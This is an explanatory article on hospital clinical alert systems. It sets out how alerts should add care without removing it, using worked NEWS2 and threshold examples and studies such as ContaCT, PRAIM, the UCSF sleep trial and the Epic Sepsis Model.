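# Clinical alert systems that add care without removing it: human oversight and safe fallback

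## What a clinical alert system does

A clinical alert system is software that reads data from a hospital's records, monitors or scanners and notifies staff when the data suggest that a patient is getting worse or that a finding is urgent. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) reviews deployed systems, most of which are for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Others cover general deterioration, in which a patient's condition worsens and the risk of death rises.

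The idea behind clinical alert systems is older than the software. Hospitals have used early warning scores, which turn a patient's vital signs into a single number, since the 1990s, according to the review *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*. According to estimates in *The Usability of Continuous Monitoring Devices With Deterioration Alerting Systems*, 5% to 10% of hospital patients suffer a cardiac arrest, an unplanned move to intensive care or a similar event. Warning signs often come first. Studies cited in *Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes* (Gentil, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) found them from minutes to eight hours before the event. An alert is meant to get someone to the bedside in that interval.

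### One patient, from vital signs to treatment

In this invented example, a 70-year-old woman is on an English surgical ward two days after a bowel operation. Her nurse measures her vital signs at 10 am and 2 pm. The hospital scores them with NEWS2, the current version of the National Early Warning Score, which the National Health Service (NHS) in England requires in its acute hospitals. The points come from the scoring chart in the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017).

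| Measurement | 10 am | Points | 2 pm | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 18 | 0 | 22 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 96% | 0 | 94% | 1 |
| Air or extra oxygen | Air | 0 | Air | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 118 | 0 | 108 | 1 |
| Pulse per minute | 92 | 1 | 104 | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature (°C) | 37.4 | 0 | 38.3 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **1** | | **6** |

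Those numbers first have to get into the record. At two Brisbane hospitals studied by Blythe, Naicker and colleagues (2024) in *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, either the bedside monitor sends the readings to the record or a nurse types them in. Elsewhere this step is slower. In the Spanish questionnaire *National Survey*, 41 of 62 responses described staff writing vital signs on paper and copying them into the electronic record afterwards, and the software can't calculate a score until they do. Only 31 of the 62 listed breathing rate among the signs that staff measured. Without that reading, the woman's 2 pm total would drop from 6 to 4.

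That difference matters because the software next compares the total with a threshold, the risk score at or above which it issues an alert. On NEWS2 the threshold is 5 for an urgent review and 7 for an emergency one. At 4 she would need a nurse's assessment and another set of readings within four to six hours. At 6, the Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) requires the nurse to tell the medical team immediately, request an urgent assessment by someone competent in acute illness and repeat the vital signs at least hourly.

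Suppose a doctor comes, suspects an infection in the patient's abdomen, sends blood tests, starts antibiotics and orders a scan. The patient's care changes only at this point. The earlier steps prepare for it, and if any of them fails (a late reading, an unread message, a doctor busy elsewhere), her care stays the same.

Clinicians can also override an alert, which means dismissing it or deciding not to follow it, and they may be right to do so. *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* describes how some hospitals let senior ward nurses override a high NEWS2 total, for instance when a treatment plan is already in place. Nurses can still call for help when the total is below 5. Automation bias, or over-reliance on an automated aid, can lead a doctor to treat a patient for sepsis because an alert wrongly suggested it (a commission error) or to miss a sick patient because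 no alert appeared (an omission error).

### Rules, point scores and learned models

NEWS2 is one way to turn data into an alert, but the simplest way is a fixed rule. A hospital might set its software to alert whenever a patient's creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, rises to one and a half times its earlier level. Hospitals also use fixed limits on vital signs to decide when to summon emergency help. In the São Paulo hospital that Gentil and colleagues studied, the limits included a breathing rate below 8 or above 28, a pulse below 40 or above 130, systolic pressure below 90 or above 180, and oxygen saturation of 90% or less. The exact numbers are a matter of judgement. A list in *Rapid response systems in acute hospital care* puts the upper limits for breathing rate and systolic pressure at 30 and 200.

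The woman's 2 pm readings cross none of these limits. Five are slightly abnormal and none is severely abnormal, which is the pattern a point score is designed to catch. The Royal College of Physicians notes that a patient can reach a total of 12 without one extreme reading, which works out as two points each for breathing, saturation, extra oxygen, blood pressure, pulse and temperature. It also cites an analysis of almost 104,000 admissions in which NEWS distinguished at-risk patients from others well, while 44 sets of fixed calling criteria tended to trigger very often. The College is defending its own score here, but that does not affect the arithmetic.

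A committee set the NEWS points by adjusting older scores according to its members' clinical opinion. In a machine-learned model, an algorithm sets the weights using past records with known outcomes. Such a model can use far more data than a chart can. Amusa and colleagues report that a sepsis model at Duke University uses 86 variables and updates its predictions every five minutes. Nobody could redo that calculation mentally, as a nurse can with a NEWS2 total.

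So hospitals need other ways to check a learned model. One is silent mode, in which a hospital runs the model on live patients, records its alerts without showing them to staff, and compares the alerts with what happened. Hospitals must also keep checking the model after deployment, because changes in patients, practice or data can alter its performance. Such a change is called drift, and a new laboratory test or a wave of a new disease could cause it.

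### How the alert reaches someone

A system can deliver the same score in different ways. An interruptive pop-up covers the record until the user acknowledges it, so it is hard to miss but takes a moment's work every time. A passive display puts the score on a chart or dashboard for staff to check when they choose, which avoids interruptions but is easy to overlook. A worklist gathers patients above some level of risk, often ranked, for a pharmacist or critical-care nurse to work through. A message goes to a team by pager or inbox, and its members may be nowhere near the patient. Some alerts also link to a set of ready-made orders, so that whoever accepts the alert can request the tests and drugs in one step.

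Pop-ups in particular cause alert fatigue, in which clinicians stop responding to alerts after seeing many that were false or not useful; Amusa and colleagues cite override rates from 49% to 96%. Passive displays have a different weakness, because a score shown without context means little. *Be Really Careful about That* (Butler, Doubleday and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 doctors and nurses about prototype displays, some listing many patients and some covering one patient in detail. The clinicians wanted to see which way the score was moving, how old the data were and what was normal for that patient. One physician would pay less attention to a high score that was falling than to a lower one that was rising. The interviews recorded what clinicians said they wanted and did not test how they would use the displays on a busy night.

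### Counting right and wrong alerts

Two numbers describe how well alerts pick out the right patients. Imagine 1,000 ward patients, of whom 50 deteriorate over the next day.

| | Deteriorates | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 110 | 150 |
| No alert | 10 | 840 | 850 |
| **Total** | **50** | **950** | **1,000** |

Sensitivity is the share of patients who have the condition, or will have the event, for whom the system alerts. Here it is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that concern a patient who has the condition or will have the event. Here it is 40 out of 150, or about 27%. A vendor could truthfully advertise the system's 80% sensitivity even though 110 of the 150 alerts nurses receive are false alarms.

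The bottom row shows the 850 patients without alerts. The system is silent for a patient when it issues no alert, either because the score is low or because the system has failed. While the software works, 10 of these 850 patients deteriorate, a little over 1%. If it crashes overnight, the system is silent for all 1,000 patients, and 50 of them deteriorate, which is 5%. Unless the screen shows that the system is down, staff cannot tell whether silence means a low score or a failure.

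### The care already in place

Wards that use alert systems already have other ways of noticing sick patients. Existing care means the checks, reviews and treatment a patient would receive without the alert system.

Patient monitoring relies mainly on scheduled vital signs. The NEWS2 response chart sets the minimum frequency by the patient's total score: every 12 hours for 0, every four to six hours for 1 to 4, hourly for 5 or 6, and continuously for 7 or more. Doctors see patients on ward rounds, usually daily, and revise the plan then. Between rounds, much depends on nurses. Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015) noted in *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* that nurses often recognise deterioration by intuition before routine measurements show it.

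When ward staff need more help, they can call a rapid response team of critical-care staff, who come to patients deteriorating outside intensive care. A 25-member panel of the Society of Critical Care Medicine strongly recommends that every hospital have such a team, with explicit criteria for calling it (Honarmand, Sebat and Wax, 2024, *Guidelines on Recognizing and Responding to Clinical Deterioration Outside the ICU*). In many hospitals, a nurse's worry is reason enough to call. Of the 4,634 calls that Gentil and colleagues analysed, 27% were based on worry alone, with no vital sign past its limit, and 40% of those patients went on to intensive care, compared with 50% for calls based on vital signs alone. The study suggests that early calls by worried nurses may spare patients intensive care, but the patients they worried about may simply have been less ill, and a retrospective study at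 one private hospital cannot determine which explanation is right. It does show that the nurses seldom worried without reason. An early warning score taken six hours before the call was low in every group, averaging between 2.2 and 2.4.

Doctors in Brisbane had reached a similar view from experience. They told Blythe and colleagues that hearing a nurse's concern mattered more to them than the score did.

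In England, patients and families can also raise the alarm through Martha's Rule. The NHS introduced it after Martha Mills, aged 13, died of sepsis in 2021 in a hospital that had not acted on her parents' concerns. Under the scheme, staff ask patients every day how they feel, and patients, families and staff can request an urgent review by a different team. NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026) counts 12,301 calls up to February 2026, of which 4,047 helped to identify acute deterioration. That is a positive predictive value of about a third, or 61% for calls from staff alone. Nearly 3,000 of the remaining calls led staff to deal with other problems, such as late medication or delayed tests. Use is growing, with a record 1,678 calls in July 2026, according to LBC's *Martha’s Rule to be extended to every hospital A&E department in England*.

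### Why wards still miss deterioration

Most of the time, nobody is checking on any given patient. A patient checked at 10 am and 2 pm can deteriorate at 11 without anyone noticing. *Continuous vs Intermittent Postoperative Vital Sign Monitoring* describes two Cleveland Clinic studies in which continuous sensors ran alongside the usual checks after surgery. Nurses missed 90% of low-oxygen episodes in one study, and routine checks missed about half of low-blood-pressure episodes in the other. Missed episodes don't necessarily lead to harm, and the critical-care guideline makes no recommendation for or against continuous monitoring of ward patients in general.

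*Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems* (Difonzo, 2019) reviewed 31 studies of how ward staff detect deterioration and found unrecorded vital signs and human factors among the recurring problems.

In other cases, staff chart the reading but no help comes. *Successfully initiating an escalation of care in acute ward settings* cites estimates that staff fail to escalate care in 10% to 50% of cases, a wide range that mostly reflects differences in how researchers count. One reason nurses hesitate is the fear of raising a false alarm, as the title of an interview study, *We Don't Want to Cry Wolf*, suggests. Late calls to the rapid response team are associated with longer hospital stays and higher mortality.

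*Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* argues that in all these failures, getting help depends on individual bedside staff raising the alarm. It proposes borrowing redundancy from safety-critical industries, which design systems to keep working when one part fails. An automated alert could give a ward a second way to get help.

A clinical alert system improves on existing care only as long as patients can still get care the way they did before. An alert is additive if it can trigger extra care and existing care stays the same when there is no alert. The system has a safe fallback if patients still have at least the care they had before it was introduced when it fails or is shut down.

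NEWS2 can reduce care as well as add it. A low total permits longer gaps between checks, and the Royal College of Physicians expects improving totals to guide staff towards less intensive monitoring. But nurses take the readings in person, and the College says that a professional's concern that a patient needs more care should always override the score. A hospital that adds a predictive model must also decide what its alerts may and may not change, even though no one at the bedside can check the model by hand.

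## The rule that an alert may add care but not remove it

The additive rule fits in two lines:

- When the system issues an alert, the patient gets existing care plus a response to the alert.
- When the system issues no alert, the patient gets existing care.

Suppose the hospital treating the woman on the surgical ward has added a learned model that wrongly gives her a low score at 2 pm. Under the rule, her nurse still takes the 2 pm readings, adds them up to 6 and calls the medical team, so she gets all the care she would have had without the model. If the hospital had instead told nurses to check patients with low model scores only every 12 hours, the same mistake would have delayed her care. Her last reading was at 10 am, so the next would be at 10 pm, giving the infection eight more hours to progress.

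The rule guarantees only that patients do no worse than before the hospital had the system, so a patient whom both the model and the staff miss may still die. The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate.

### Counting the gain

Suppose 20 patients on a hospital's wards deteriorate in a week, and staff alone would catch 14 of them. An alert model flags 12 of the 20, including 3 whom staff would have missed.

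| | Staff alone catch | Staff alone miss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| **Total** | **14** | **6** | **20** |

If the alerts are additive and staff act on every flag, staff catch their usual 14 patients plus 3 more, for a total of 17. If the hospital has staff check only the flagged patients, they catch 12, two fewer than with no software, because nobody checks the five unflagged patients whom staff used to find.

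The hospital can also lose the gain in a less obvious way, even if it keeps all its checks. If staff relax a little when the model gives no alert, and miss 3 of the 5 unflagged patients they used to catch, the total is back to 14, although nobody changed a policy or decided to remove any care.

One formula covers all of these cases:

Gain = flagged cases that staff would have missed − unflagged cases that staff newly miss

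It gives 3 − 0 = 3 for additive use, 3 − 5 = −2 for checking only flagged patients, and 3 − 3 = 0 for the relaxed staff.

The formula does not include the model's sensitivity. The model in the example has a sensitivity of 60%, lower than the 70% that staff achieve alone, yet it still adds three patients. A model that flagged exactly the 14 patients staff already catch would have a higher sensitivity and add none. A hospital therefore can't calculate its gain from the sensitivity a vendor reports, and needs to know which patients its own staff miss. Running the model in silent mode helps with that, but it can't be used to measure how many patients staff will newly miss, because staff who never see alerts can't start to rely on the absence of one.

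The formula also omits whether staff act on the flags and how much sooner patients get help. If staff act on only two of the three useful flags, the gain drops to two. The formula also doesn't count the benefit of an alert that brings help an hour sooner to someone staff would have found anyway, though in stroke care that earlier help is the main benefit.

### The rule in US law

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, includes the additive rule in its definition of radiological computer aided triage and notification software (21 CFR 892.2080). According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, this software notifies a list of clinicians when a scan that looks urgent is ready for review. It does not point to a place on the image. It "does not remove cases from a reading queue", and it runs in parallel with the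 standard of care, "which remains the default option for all cases". Standard of care here means existing care.

Because those sentences define the class, software that took normal-looking scans out of the queue would fall outside it. According to FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020), a new type of device starts in class III, the strictest, whatever its risk. Once the agency has created a lower class, later products can enter it by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already in it. A company that wants this easier route has to build a device that doesn't remove scans from the queue.

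Companies still use the class, and the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists a clearance under it in March 2026. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that in April 2026 the FDA refused a petition from the radiology company Harrison.ai to exempt this class and three others from premarket review under certain conditions. Harrison.ai had argued, among other things, that radiologists would readily notice if the software got worse. The FDA replied that the true diagnosis might not be known until after the software had contributed to a wrong one.

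### ContaCT, the first device in the class

The regulation grew out of one product, ContaCT, which Viz.ai submitted in September 2017 and the FDA authorised in February 2018. ContaCT looks for large vessel occlusion, a blockage in one of the brain's main arteries and a common cause of stroke. Doctors can often remove the clot through a catheter, an operation called thrombectomy, but the longer they wait, the more brain tissue dies.

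The FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics reproduces, describes how Viz.ai's software handles a suspected stroke. The patient has a CT angiogram, a scan that uses injected dye to show the blood vessels. The scan goes to a radiologist as usual, and the hospital's system automatically sends a copy to Viz.ai's server. The software rejects unusable scans, traces the large vessels and measures how far the dye extends along them. If the filled length is less than 60 mm, the software notifies a specialist in the brain's blood vessels by phone. The specialist can preview a compressed image on the phone but must open the full scan on a diagnostic screen before making decisions about care.

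The FDA then worked through the four possible results, much as one would check the rule by hand.

| Blockage? | Alert? | What happens | Change from existing care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Specialist looks at once; radiologist also reads the scan | Specialist involved sooner |
| Yes | No | Radiologist reads the scan and calls the specialist | None |
| No | Yes | Specialist looks and dismisses it; radiologist also reads the scan | A little of the specialist's time |
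| No | No | Radiologist reads the scan | None |

In every row, a radiologist reads the scan. The FDA concluded that if the alert system misses a blockage, the usual workflow still applies, so the patient faces no added risk.

Viz.ai tested the software on 300 past scans from two US sites, about half of them with a blockage. The software detected 87.8% of the blockages and correctly sent no alert for 89.6% of the scans without one. The company measured the time saved in the 44 cases where the software had caught a blockage and the report recorded when a radiologist had originally called the specialist. Only 85 of the 300 reports recorded that time. In the 44 cases, the radiologists' calls came an average of 58.7 minutes after the scan and the software's notifications 7.3 minutes after, a difference of about 51 minutes. The software was no faster in two of them.

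The FDA acknowledged that using this subset might bias the result but judged the difference too large for bias to explain. The average still includes only patients whose blockages ContaCT detected, and the software would have saved no time for those it missed. If the 44 were typical, the saving across all blockages would be nearer 45 minutes.

Faster notification also doesn't necessarily lead to faster treatment. In *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested Viz.ai's software at four Houston stroke centres. They switched it on at one hospital after another, mostly in random order, to reduce the chance of mistaking general improvement over time for an effect of the software. Among 243 patients who had a thrombectomy, the time from arrival to the start of the operation fell by 11.2 minutes after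 adjustment. The median before the switch was 100 minutes. The software also gave doctors scans on their phones and a group messaging system, so these features may account for some of the reduction.

Deaths also fell, from 31% to 13%, but this comparison was unadjusted, and the share of patients who regained their independence did not change. An 11-minute saving seems unlikely to explain so large a fall. The important limit for the additive rule is that the trial included only patients who had the operation, so anyone whose blockage was missed by both the software and the doctors never entered the data. The trial is decent evidence that alerts speed up care, but it doesn't show how the absence of an alert affects patients.

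### A tool that cancels checks

Existing care is not always good for patients, and the plainest example is waking them at night to take their blood pressure. *Recent Evidence on Factors and Potential Interventions Affecting Patient Sleep* describes a study of neurology inpatients in which staff interrupted sleep on 92% of nights, leaving a longest unbroken stretch of about four hours. It also describes a study of 354 stable children after surgery. Overnight checks found an abnormal reading in 62% of them, but only 1.4% went to intensive care. (Staff did often respond to the readings, usually with medication, so the checks weren't idle.)

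Nader Najafi and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) built a tool to cut overnight checks of vital signs, and tested it in 2019. *Using a Real-Time Prediction Algorithm to Improve Sleep in the Hospital* (Ko, 2022) summarises the trial. A model used each patient's current data to estimate whether the night's vital signs would be normal. If that looked likely, the patient's doctor got a notification and could cancel the night checks or dismiss the message, either for an hour or until the next day. The researchers randomly assigned 1,930 hospital stays, none in intensive care, to the tool or to usual care.

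| | Tool | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 966 | 964 |
| Night checks, average per night | 0.97 | 1.41 |
| Longest chance to sleep, hours | 4.95 | 4.57 |
| Delirium | 11% | 13% |
| Moves to intensive care | 49 | 47 |
| Rapid response calls | 68 | 55 |
| Emergency resuscitation calls | 2 | 9 |

The trial failed in its main aim of reducing delirium, the acute confusion that often affects hospital patients. The difference in delirium could easily be due to chance. Patients got about 23 more minutes in which to sleep. None of the safety differences was statistically significant either, and they were in different directions.

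This result is moderately reassuring. With numbers this size, the true effect could be anywhere from about two extra moves to intensive care per 100 stays to two fewer. Counting the moves also doesn't show whether they came late, which is the harm one would expect from checking patients less often. And the experiment removed less care than planned. MDedge's *Reducing night-time checks is safe and helps patients sleep* reports that in 35% of cases staff took the vital signs despite the doctor's order, which Najafi and colleagues suspected was due to habit. The average patient therefore lost less than one check every two nights, and the safety results apply to a reduction of that size. Ko adds that the patients averaged 53 years old, so the effect on those over 65, who are more prone to delirium, remains unknown.

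NEJM Journal Watch gives the model's accuracy as 84% for normal nights and 70% for abnormal ones. The design limited the effect of its errors because a doctor who knew the patient made each decision, and the rest of the patient's care continued. The UCSF tool also has a safe fallback, even though it breaks the rule against removing care. It removes care by sending a message, so if the software crashes, no message goes out and the nurses continue their rounds. The dangerous error is a wrong notification, but that leaves a record and a doctor looks at it.

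### Adding and removing in one system

The German mammography study PRAIM used a single product that gives both kinds of signal. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 screening sites. In the German programme, two radiologists read every mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, a group of radiologists confers and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests.

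The software, from the company Vara, sorted the examinations by how suspicious they looked. It labelled the least suspicious, a little over half, "normal" in the radiologists' worklist before anyone read them. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it had a "safety net". The radiologist first read the mammogram without further help, and an alert appeared only if they judged it unsuspicious. The alert marked the worrying area and prompted a second look, and the radiologist could accept or reject it.

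The safety net is a clean case of an additive alert, since the reading it adds to has already taken place. In the 260,739 women whose mammograms at least one radiologist read with the software, the results ran as follows:

| Safety net | Women |
|---|---|
| Software judged the examination highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist had called it unsuspicious, so the alert appeared | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
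| Woman recalled for tests | 541 |
| Cancer found | 204 |

Both radiologists still read every scan, including those labelled "normal", but they seem to give the labelled ones less attention. They spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations labelled normal and 30 seconds on those with no label. The normal ones may simply have been easier to read, but Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the label may make radiologists less likely to recall a healthy woman by mistake, through automation bias.

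Overall, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, a rise of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and recalled slightly fewer women. These figures are heavily adjusted because the study was not randomised. Radiologists chose whether to use the software for each examination, and some read the "normal" examinations in Vara's viewer, then switched to another program for the harder cases. Before adjustment, the rates were 6.4 with the software and 6.0 without it.

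The gain formula can be roughly applied to the study's published counts. The first term is the 204 safety-net cancers, which Eisemann and colleagues say radiologists would otherwise have missed. The second term comes from the examinations the software rated normal. Without the software's viewer, radiologists found 25 cancers in 107,164 of these examinations, or 2.3 per 10,000. With it, they found 20 in 154,891, or 1.3 per 10,000. At the rate without the viewer, they would have found about 36, so perhaps 16 women had cancers that radiologists newly missed. The gain is then 204 − 16 = 188 cancers, or 0.7 per 1,000 women, which is well within the range of the study's adjusted estimate.

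The estimate of 16 newly missed cancers is uncertain, because counts this small are compatible with anything from none to about 33. The same gap could also appear without any missed cancers if radiologists who noticed something odd in a "normal" scan moved to the other program to examine it. Still, hospitals and screening programmes ought to do this calculation, because a headline detection rate seldom reveals how many cancers were newly missed.

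### When removing care may be worth it

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the examinations labelled normal. Reading work would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15%, and detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without the software. The rough formula also gives a net gain, of 204 − 36 = 168 cancers, even if all 36 cancers expected in that group were missed.

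The best argument against treating the additive rule as absolute is that radiologists are scarce, and hours they spend on mammograms that almost never show cancer are unavailable for other work. Some studies have tested software in screening rather than only calculating its effects. Eisemann and colleagues cite the randomised MASAI trial, in which software decided whether one radiologist or two would read each mammogram. Cancer detection rose by 20% (confidence interval 0% to 50%), and recalls rose from 2.0% to 2.2%. In another study, ScreenTrustCAD, software plus one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls.

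The 36 women are not the same people as the 204, so removing care can find more cancers in total while leaving some women worse off than if the software had never existed. The formula doesn't show this tradeoff because it counts only totals. The additive rule forbids it. A trial can measure the size of the tradeoff, but I don't expect one to settle whether to accept it, which is partly a moral question.

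Removal also makes a system more dependent on the model staying accurate. *Diagnostic accuracy* results from Britain illustrate this.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography software on 115,973 past mammograms from the National Health Service. In a simulation, replacing the second reader with the software cut reading time by 32% and raised detection by 17.7%. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 live cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, and found that the data had shifted enough to require a new threshold. If the software had already replaced a reader, it would have been using the old threshold to help decide whom to recall.

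The case for removing care is strongest where the care does harm or takes up scarce staff time, and where a trial has followed the patients who lose it. Night checks in stable patients and second readings of low-risk mammograms are reasonable candidates. A hospital that has only a model's accuracy figures lacks that trial evidence, so the sensible default is to let alerts add care but not remove it.

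### What the guarantee depends on

The additive rule can still leave people worse off if the extra care does harm, if the absence of an alert changes what staff do, or if other patients or routine care suffer as a result.

The extra care from a ContaCT alert is a specialist looking at a scan, which can hardly hurt the patient. Other alerts lead to drugs, tests and operations, and in a randomised trial of kidney-injury alerts, more patients died at some hospitals when the alerts were on. PRAIM's safety net also led to false alarms, as 337 of the 541 women recalled after an accepted alert did not have cancer. Another 61 had ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, which might never have become invasive. Treatment may have saved some of these women and put others through unnecessary surgery.

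The effect of a missing alert is harder to control, because staff may look less carefully even if the hospital keeps every scheduled check. In experiments, readers have missed more abnormalities when a computer aid failed to mark them. The FDA's finding that a stroke missed by the software carries no added risk assumes that radiologists read unflagged scans as carefully as before. Four years after authorising ContaCT, the agency wrote to health care providers because reports from real-world use suggested that some did not understand what such software was for. It reminded them in *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022) that an unflagged scan may still show a blockage and that misuse could lead to injury or death.

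An alert for one patient can also delay care for others. The FDA's 2020 order lists delayed reading of other patients' scans among the risks of this device class. Manufacturers can only partly reduce this risk. FDA (2023) cleared software from Annalise-AI that flags bleeding in the brain and never lowers a scan's existing priority. But if a flagged scan moves from tenth place to first, the nine scans it passes all wait longer, even if their priority labels stay the same. Similarly, when a nurse leaves a round to answer an alert, the patients she has not yet reached wait longer.

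## Thresholds, false alerts and alert fatigue

Every alert takes staff time, and the threshold a hospital sets largely determines the total. A lower threshold catches more of the patients who will deteriorate, but it also sends staff to more patients who won't.

### Why most alerts are false

Positive predictive value depends on the model's sensitivity, its false-positive rate (among patients who stay well, the share who get an alert) and the prevalence (the share of all patients who will deteriorate).

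Take 400 ward patients, of whom 2% deteriorate within a day. That makes 8 who deteriorate and 392 who don't. Suppose the model has a sensitivity of 50% and a false-positive rate of 5%. It alerts for 4 of the 8 and for about 20 of the 392, so staff get about 24 alerts and only 17% of them are true. In general:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

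A false-positive rate of 5% produces about 20 false alerts among the 392 people without the condition, and only 8 people have it. If the hospital raises the threshold until the false-positive rate is 1%, the sensitivity might fall to 30%.

| Per day, 400 patients | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 50% | 30% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 1% |
| True alerts | 4.0 | 2.4 |
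| False alerts | 19.6 | 3.9 |
| All alerts | 23.6 | 6.3 |
| Positive predictive value | 17% | 38% |
| Deteriorating patients with no alert | 4.0 | 5.6 |

The calculation is quicker with odds. Before any alert, the odds that a patient will deteriorate are 8 to 392, or 1 to 49. An alert multiplies those odds by the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. At the lower threshold that ratio is 10, so the odds become 10 to 49, a probability of 17%. For half of the alerts to be true on this ward, the sensitivity would have to be 49 times the false-positive rate.

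The share of alerts that are correct depends as much on how common the condition is as on the model. *Diagnostic potential of extended inflammation parameters for sepsis identification* reports that one set of blood markers has a positive predictive value of 16.6% where 2% of patients have sepsis, 35.2% where 5% do and 63.4% where 15% do. A vendor's figure from a group of very sick patients is therefore a poor guide to performance on an ordinary ward.

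### Choosing a threshold

Staff time limits how many alerts a hospital can handle each day. If a critical-care nurse needs 20 minutes to read a patient's record and visit the bedside, a hospital with four hours of nurse time available per day can handle 12 alerts. It can run the model in silent mode, count how many patients score above each possible threshold, and choose the one that would produce 12 alerts a day.

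DIHI, Duke University's health innovation institute, reported in April 2026 that its deterioration model sends 8.7 pages a day to one charge nurse at the university's main hospital. Before switching the model on at Duke Regional Hospital, the institute logged 119 notifications over three months and began comparing them with the patients' outcomes. It plans to set that hospital's thresholds based on the model's performance and the nurses' capacity.

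Capacity doesn't settle whether the alerts are worth the time, though. For that, a hospital has to say how much worse it is to miss a patient than to send a nurse to someone who is fine. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain a standard way of doing so, called net benefit:

Net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence) × *w*

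The weight *w* comes from the lowest risk at which a clinician would want to act. Their example is a doctor who would do up to ten prostate biopsies to find one dangerous cancer. That doctor's threshold is a 10% risk, or odds of 1 to 9, so *w* is 1/9. In effect, the doctor regards a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

Net benefit multiplied by the number of patients equals the number of true alerts minus *w* times the number of false alerts. The results for the 400 ward patients follow.

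| A miss is as bad as | *w* | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 false alerts | 1/19 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| 9 false alerts | 1/9 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 4 false alerts | 1/4 | −0.9 | 1.4 |

A hospital with no alerts scores zero, so a negative score means the alerts do more harm than good. The thresholds score the same when a miss is about as bad as ten false alerts, because the lower threshold adds 1.6 true alerts and 15.7 false ones a day. Only 9% of the added alerts are true, compared with 17% of all 24 alerts, so anyone who looks only at the average will overestimate the benefit of a lower threshold.

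There is no correct value of *w* to look up. Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026), in *From Algorithm to Bedside*, point out that a false sepsis alert takes up nursing time, leads to unneeded antibiotics and tries the staff's patience, while a miss may be fatal. The weight also depends on what the alert leads to. Vickers and his co-authors imagine a drug that causes serious side effects in 1% of patients and cuts heart attacks by a tenth. If a side effect is as bad as a heart attack, the drug is worth giving only to people whose risk of a heart attack is at least 10%. If the drug cuts heart attacks by a fifth, that threshold drops to 5%. By the same reasoning, an alert that only brings a nurse to the bedside should have a lower threshold than one that starts antibiotics.

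When an alert adds to usual care without replacing any of it, staff still find some patients on their own. A missed alert therefore does less harm than it might seem to, and a true alert about a patient already being treated has almost no benefit. A hospital that assumes staff would have missed every patient the alert correctly flags will set its threshold too low.

Net benefit also falls when a model's predicted risks are wrong, even if it ranks patients well. Vickers and his co-authors give the example of dividing a model's predictions by ten. The patients stay in the same order, but one with a 40% risk gets a prediction of 4% and may go without a biopsy he needs. The same score can also mean different risks at two hospitals, so a threshold copied from one to the other may be badly wrong.

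### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Hundreds of American hospitals learned about false alerts from the sepsis model that Epic Systems, an electronic health records vendor, released in 2018. The model calculated a score for each patient every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked it against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan from December 2018 to October 2019.

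Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. At a threshold of 6, the model alerted for 6,971 stays (18% of the total). It caught 843 of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709, giving a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%.

Epic's sepsis model had an area under the curve of 0.63. This measure is the chance that the model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how sepsis was defined. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, so the model partly learned to detect what doctors already suspected. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the one federal agencies use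 and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened.

The model caught only 183 patients who had not received timely antibiotics, which is the study's most useful number for judging an additive alert. Staff would have had to look into 38 alerted stays to find each of these patients. The 183 is also an upper limit on how many could have benefited, since some may have gained little from earlier treatment.

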